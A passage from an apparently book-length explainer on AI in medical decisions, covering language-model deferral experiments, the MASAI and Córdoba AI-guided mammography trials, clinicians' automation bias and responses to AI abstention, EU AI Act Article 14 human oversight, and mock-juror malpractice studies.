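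A language model can also respond to uncertainty by asking for more information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models a choice between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact, and passing the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by presenting each patient four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence.

The models were Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two of them chose different actions. With all the evidence available, Gemini made a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen still asked for more information on half of them. The models had no information about how much evidence remained.

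For Qwen, the researchers compared this with a simpler choice between making a diagnosis and abstaining. Their results imply the following counts:

| Outcome in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Share of diagnoses that were right | 77% | 72% |

A good deferral rule should make a model more accurate on the cases it keeps. Here Qwen kept fewer cases and was slightly less accurate on them. With the extra options, it avoided 14 of its 32 earlier mistakes but no longer correctly diagnosed 43 cases it had previously got right. It lost some of those diagnoses by asking for more information when none was left. It also made new mistakes and new correct diagnoses.

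Qwen's choice of question helped little. It made a diagnosis 68% of the time with the fact it requested, compared with 57% with a random fact. But about the same share of those diagnoses were right, 65% with the requested fact and 67% with the random one. The requested fact may have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

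## The MASAI trial of AI-guided mammography screening

CoDoC's mammography results came from past records, so no woman's care depended on them. In Sweden, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) let an AI system decide how many radiologists would read the screening mammograms of about 53,000 women. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

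Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas and, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), scored each one from 1 to 98. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe.

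About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If one radiologist reads 900 of 1,000 mammograms and two read the other 100, the total is 1,100 readings, 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed when two radiologists read every mammogram. The reduction in the trial was 44%.

### Why the trial counted interval cancers

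Further tests soon reveal a screening programme's false alarms. Missed cancers are harder to count, because a woman with a clear result doesn't get a biopsy, and at first her record looks the same whether or not she has a tumour. This is the selective-labels problem again, but here time partly solves it, because some of the missed tumours later cause symptoms and doctors diagnose them.

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. For women with no further screening scheduled, MASAI counted cancers diagnosed within two years of their last screening. Interval cancers are a good check for blind spots because they show what both the program and the radiologist missed, and diagnosing them doesn't depend on either one's assessment of the image.

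Some tumours appear or grow after the mammogram, so not every interval cancer is a screening mistake. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier image. Random assignment accounts for this, because new tumours should be about equally common in both groups. The interval cancer count can also understate the number of missed tumours, because a slow-growing tumour that everyone misses may cause no symptoms before the next screening and then look like a new cancer found on time.

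### The results

| | AI group | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in cancers found at screening is well established. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives a ratio of 1.29 between the two detection rates, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.51. The result for interval cancers is much less certain, with a ratio of 0.88 and a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

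MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Under its protocol, AI-guided screening would pass if the confidence interval excluded an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above, so AI-guided screening passed narrowly.

This doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Given the control group's rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, the confidence interval runs from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 to 0.3 more. But ecancer reports the 12% difference as a reduction caused by AI. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called it a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). It would be clinically relevant if the difference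 is real. If readers can spot only 20–30% of interval cancers in advance, preventing 12% would be a large part of what is possible. But a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming an effect of that size. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

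Gommers and colleagues present the counts of aggressive subtypes only as a description, although the difference, 43 against 59, looks more striking. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in ten.

Whether 20% is an acceptable margin is a matter of judgement. It means tolerating up to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women in exchange for less work reading mammograms. The observed rate was lower with AI, which makes the trade-off look better, but the trial was designed to test whether the rate stayed within the margin.

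### Overdiagnosis

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, the AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355, although two random groups of nearly equal size should have about the same number. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 65. Some of the extra cancers were probably caught early, and their equivalents in the control group will turn up at a later screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman, who may then have surgery she didn't need.

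The sensitivity figures can't show which of these explanations is correct. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it was 338/420 in the AI group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the calculation counts harmless cancers the same as dangerous ones.

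There is good evidence against this concern. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancer, from 70.9% to 78.3%, but not for in-situ cancer, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue and is the type most often linked to overdiagnosis. Still, some small invasive tumours might never have caused symptoms. If the 76 additional cancers were mostly early finds, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in the next screening round, but the published trial covers only one round.

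### What the AI was allowed to decide

A person looked at every mammogram in the trial. The AI's score determined how much human attention each image received, and an image with a low score had one reader instead of two.

Suppose the program always gives a low score to a certain kind of tumour, and that one radiologist finds 70% of these tumours while two find 85%. Of 100 such tumours, ordinary screening would find 85, and MASAI's rule, which assigns low-scoring images to one radiologist, would find 70. A program that cleared low-scoring images by itself would find none. Missing 15 more tumours than ordinary screening is serious, but the loss could go unnoticed in a trial if the AI helped enough with other tumours.

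Transpara gives low scores to many cancers that are found later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian mammograms.

| Share of cancers with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 (used in MASAI) | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

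Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the images for more than half of these interval cancers. The newer version was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find, but no better at recognising the ones they miss. Many of the missed cancers were probably not visible on the image, so no program that works only from the image could have flagged them. The other 45% are more hopeful, because the program would have given its highest score to the images of women who had received a clear result.

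### Routing and marking

The AI group differed from the control group in two ways, because the program chose how many readers examined each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Every woman in the AI group got both, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take four groups: one where the program only chose the number of readers, one where it only marked suspicious areas, one where it did both, and one where it did neither.

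Removing a second reader can't by itself reveal a cancer, so something else must explain the 76 additional cancers. The AI's marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to tumours they would have overlooked. A score of 10 may have made them look harder, or the lighter workload may have given them more time for each image.

Two other studies fit the idea that routing saves work while the marks find cancers, but their designs and populations differed, so the comparison is weak. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises, one radiologist read each mammogram, with or without AI support. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, although the program didn't change the number of readers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* calculated that triage would have saved 39.6% of the work on 306,839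 past mammograms and left detection almost unchanged, at 8.0 per 1,000 compared with 8.1.

Marks may also do harm if a radiologist becomes less careful when the program marks nothing, which would be a form of automation bias. The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* avoided this by hiding the AI's results from the ordinary readers. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked at the image again with the AI's marks. Any cancer found this way was clearly detected because of the program.

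### Who was missing from the trial

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI product and one type of mammography machine. AJMC reports that 16 radiologists read the mammograms and that all but two had more than five years' experience. Less experienced radiologists might be a weaker safeguard when working alone, or might gain more from the AI's marks.

The improvement in sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But the researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so no one can tell from the results whether the program did worse for women of a particular ethnic background.

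Scores can also behave differently in another country or with another product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and found a distribution shift when the system ran on live images, so the researchers had to set new thresholds.

Loss of skill is a slower risk. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI marks for years may become worse at finding tumours without them, and new radiologists may never learn to. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, counts breast screening among the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps, but that evidence concerns radiologists who are using AI at the time. MASAI didn't test whether its radiologists read differently without AI afterwards, and most of them had learned the job before the trial. Kristina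 Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that screening programmes should introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously. They could monitor skill by having radiologists read a random sample of images with the AI switched off.

### Letting AI clear images alone

A Spanish trial went further than MASAI by testing a procedure in which the same version of Transpara cleared low-risk images without any human reading. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) reported it in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, and an OncoDaily article of the same title gives the details. The trial included 31,301 women who attended screening in Córdoba. The program declared images with scores of 1 to 7 normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. For safety, every woman's images were also read twice in parallel without AI.

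The AI procedure needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard method. It also recalled about 220 more women for further tests, a relative increase of 14.8%, and so failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Detection rose by 35% for in-situ cancers and about 10% for invasive ones, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this trial than in MASAI.

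The standard readings found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 women whose images the program cleared, or about one in 1,800. Nine of the 11 had been examined with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although fewer than half of all the women were. Eleven cases are too few to prove a blind spot, but they are reason to look for one. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers want further study of AI in tomosynthesis and of the legal and safety questions that unread images raise.

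The researchers know about the 11 cancers only because radiologists also read the cleared images. In a programme that left those images unread, these cancers would be found as interval cancers or at a later screening. The trial can't show how many cancers both methods missed or which method would have had fewer interval cancers, because a woman recalled by either one had further tests. A programme that adopts this procedure could keep part of the check by sending a random share of cleared images to a radiologist.

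### Adoption and the British trial

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that some Danish programmes have too, largely because of staff shortages. In routine screening in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.

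England began a much larger randomised trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each image, as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores the image first, and one or two people then read it knowing the score. In every group, at least one person reads each image, and an image with a very high score always goes to a further expert or panel.

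The EDITH trial fills several of MASAI's gaps. It randomly assigns different AI products to about 30 screening centres and will compare results by ethnicity, income and breast density. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

The first main analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. Interval cancers will be analysed later, after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening, so the early results could show that AI finds more cancers before anyone knows which ones it missed.

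## How clinicians act on wrong advice and on an AI that abstains

A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, but this protects women from the AI's mistakes only if the radiologist notices them, which automation bias makes less likely. An AI that abstains could avoid the problem by withholding advice that is probably wrong. Calculations of the benefit, including CoDoC's, usually assume that clinicians who get no advice decide just as they would without the AI.

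Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, or none. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

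### An experiment with nearly ideal abstention

The researchers wrote up 45 real cases, each with the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the causes. An AI model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions, for a total of 135 predictions.

Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's scores. The remaining 134 saw a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". This version withheld at least one score in three of the six cases.

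The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They picked 28, about 90% of which were wrong. A real system doesn't have the right answers, so it would still show the errors it was confident about. The researchers state that the experimental version withheld every wrong prediction, but the paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 91% for the 107 predictions that stayed visible, so about ten of those were probably wrong too. Even so, the study tests how people respond to nearly ideal abstention.

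For the conditions with withheld predictions, the clinicians' treatment decisions were as follows:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Not treated, among patients who needed the treatment (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated, among patients who did not need it (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to omit more necessary treatment. Abstention prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still omitted more necessary treatment. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, 42 would have gone without it when the AI abstained, compared with 31 when there was no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

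The increase in untreated patients was statistically significant, but the researchers had registered diagnosis, not treatment, as their main outcome before collecting data. Clinicians diagnosed 62% of these conditions correctly when the AI abstained, about the same as the 63% they diagnosed correctly without AI. The share of diseases they missed rose from 39% to 46%, but this change was not statistically significant. The evidence that abstention makes doctors overlook disease is therefore weaker than it appears from the treatment figures.

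Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have affected the later ones. In the group whose AI sometimes abstained, the false negative rate for the 107 predictions that stayed visible fell from 15% in the early cases to 11% in the later ones. This is some evidence against a general drift towards less treatment, although good advice could have hidden such a drift.

### Why an abstention may look like good news

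Before seeing any scores, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Suppose a doctor sees a score of 85 for heart failure, 20 for COPD and no score for pneumonia. The doctor may assume that the AI would have shown a high score if it had found pneumonia. Heart failure would also explain the patient's breathlessness, so the doctor may stop looking for another cause.

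Jabbour and colleagues suggest similar reasons, including availability bias, the tendency to consider something more likely because it comes to mind easily. Their study can't separate these explanations. But clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained than when they had no AI, so the message seems to have affected how they saw the case.

The effect appeared mainly in clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. Among these 181, the false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose from 35% to 37%. Experience with these tools may teach people what an abstention means, but the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was due to chance. The clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician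 assistants.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. But when the AI abstained, the false negative rate rose by about the same amount in both groups.

A hospital that uses past records to plan deferral would assume a false negative rate of 31% on these cases. If clinicians behave as they did in this experiment, the true rate would be 42%, and the planned division of work might no longer be the best one.

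### How experience and training affect automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

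| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience gave more protection against wrong advice in a later study. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology trainees written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early trainees recommended the right next step 77% of the time with a correct estimate and 45% with a wrong one. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 91% and 89%.

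The two studies differ in ways that may explain why experience helped more in the second. Its participants read descriptions of the findings instead of having to spot them on an image. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the trainees did not first receive a run of correct advice. Advanced trainees rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, while early trainees rated theirs at 3. Many early trainees thus seem to have doubted advice that still influenced them.

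Physicians trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable.

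### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, doctors never learned what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians immediate feedback, which might have exposed a bad system, but most still followed the AI.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both labels was 50, because the two recovery rates differed by 50 percentage points.

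The recoveries in this table follow from the average share of patients whom the physicians treated:

| AI's label | Patients | Treated | Expected recoveries | Average rating of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 30 | 27 | 19 | 69.5 |
| Less sensitive | 30 | 17 | 14 | 51 |

The physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have concluded the labels were right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and about 70% of them recovered in both. As with the pneumonia model, treatment decisions shaped the results, which then seemed to support the wrong pattern.

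In the second experiment the drug was useless: 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. They had seen many patients take the drug and recover, which can create the illusion that the drug caused the recoveries.

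Some of this behaviour may have been reasonable. The disease was fictional, so the physicians had no knowledge to check the label against, and doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell them whether anyone had tested the AI. The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels without mention of AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public, so the problem may be trust in labels generally. The physicians' view of the AI's reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

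### Why AI help raises accuracy in other studies

Other experiments have found that AI makes doctors more accurate. The difference in findings depends largely on how often the advice is wrong, as the full results of Jabbour and colleagues' study show. The last row below averages the results for the two kinds of prediction, weighted by the number of each.

| Correct treatment decisions | No AI | All advice shown | AI sometimes abstained |
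|---|---|---|---|
| 28 predictions, mostly wrong | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| 107 predictions, mostly right | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| All 135 | 73% | 75% | 77% |

Showing all the advice cost 12 percentage points on the first kind of prediction and gained 5 on the second. If *w* is the share of predictions of the first kind, the gains and losses balance when

5 × (1 − *w*) = 12 × *w*

which gives *w* = 5/17, or about 29%. Here the share was 21%, so the advice helped slightly overall. Experiments on automation bias often include more errors than that in order to measure the response to them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues half of their estimates.

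An AI that is wrong in 10% of cases can therefore help doctors on average and still harm the patients in its blind spot. Its confidence is no lower for those patients, so it gives doctors no reason to trust the advice less.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of an AI assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

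When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see the assistant's output, and 39% of the time if the assistant ran unseen in the background. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Because doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer, counting every shared error as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. The comparison favoured the assistant, because doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

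In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common error in 21 arteries instead of 88. Of their 800 readings, 33 were right without the AI and wrong with it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to Cusacovich and colleagues, the model did well in that trial when it worked alone. But in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient management decisions.

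### Remedies

One possible remedy is to show clinicians how reliable each piece of advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians who had training in AI, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and serious errors planted in the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

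The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models may easily detect an error a researcher has planted, but they might give a green light to an error they would also make. The trial combined two cues, the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, so it can't show which one helped.

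Another remedy is to have doctors reach a decision before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent judgement, as in the British screening study that hid the AI's results from the first readers, but doctors may still abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. The effect of this order on jurors, tested in a malpractice experiment described below, is clearer than its effect on doctors' accuracy.

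A system can also give reasons for its advice so that the doctor can check them, but Cusacovich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations alone do not reliably prevent overreliance. Another approach is to make the person explain the decision, as Wisconsin does with judges who consider a COMPAS score. However, a judge can write down reasons after the score has influenced the decision.

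### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law relies on human oversight to limit the harm from AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

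Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors lowered the scores even of physicians who had taken a course on AI. Article 14 would offer more protection if it required developers to measure how often users catch the system's mistakes, for example by planting known errors in a test.

The Act passed in 2024 with a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a European army's version of Maven.

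### The legal risk of overruling AI

A doctor with the authority to overrule an AI may still hesitate to do so. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on mock-juror research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the first study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed.

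| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right.

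These results concern a doctor who dismisses an AI's warning and turns out to be wrong. They don't show a legal risk for a doctor who orders another scan after the AI finds nothing. Fear of lawsuits may therefore lead doctors to order unnecessary tests after false alarms without discouraging them from looking for diseases the AI missed. That fear could still cause harm when a warning leads to a risky treatment.

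A second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan and that the radiologist had disagreed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase from 52.9% to 74.7% is 41%. The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both versions, and a second reading takes time.

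Real juries discuss a case and hear from experts, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Those disclosures could give courts the kind of error rates that made mock jurors more lenient.
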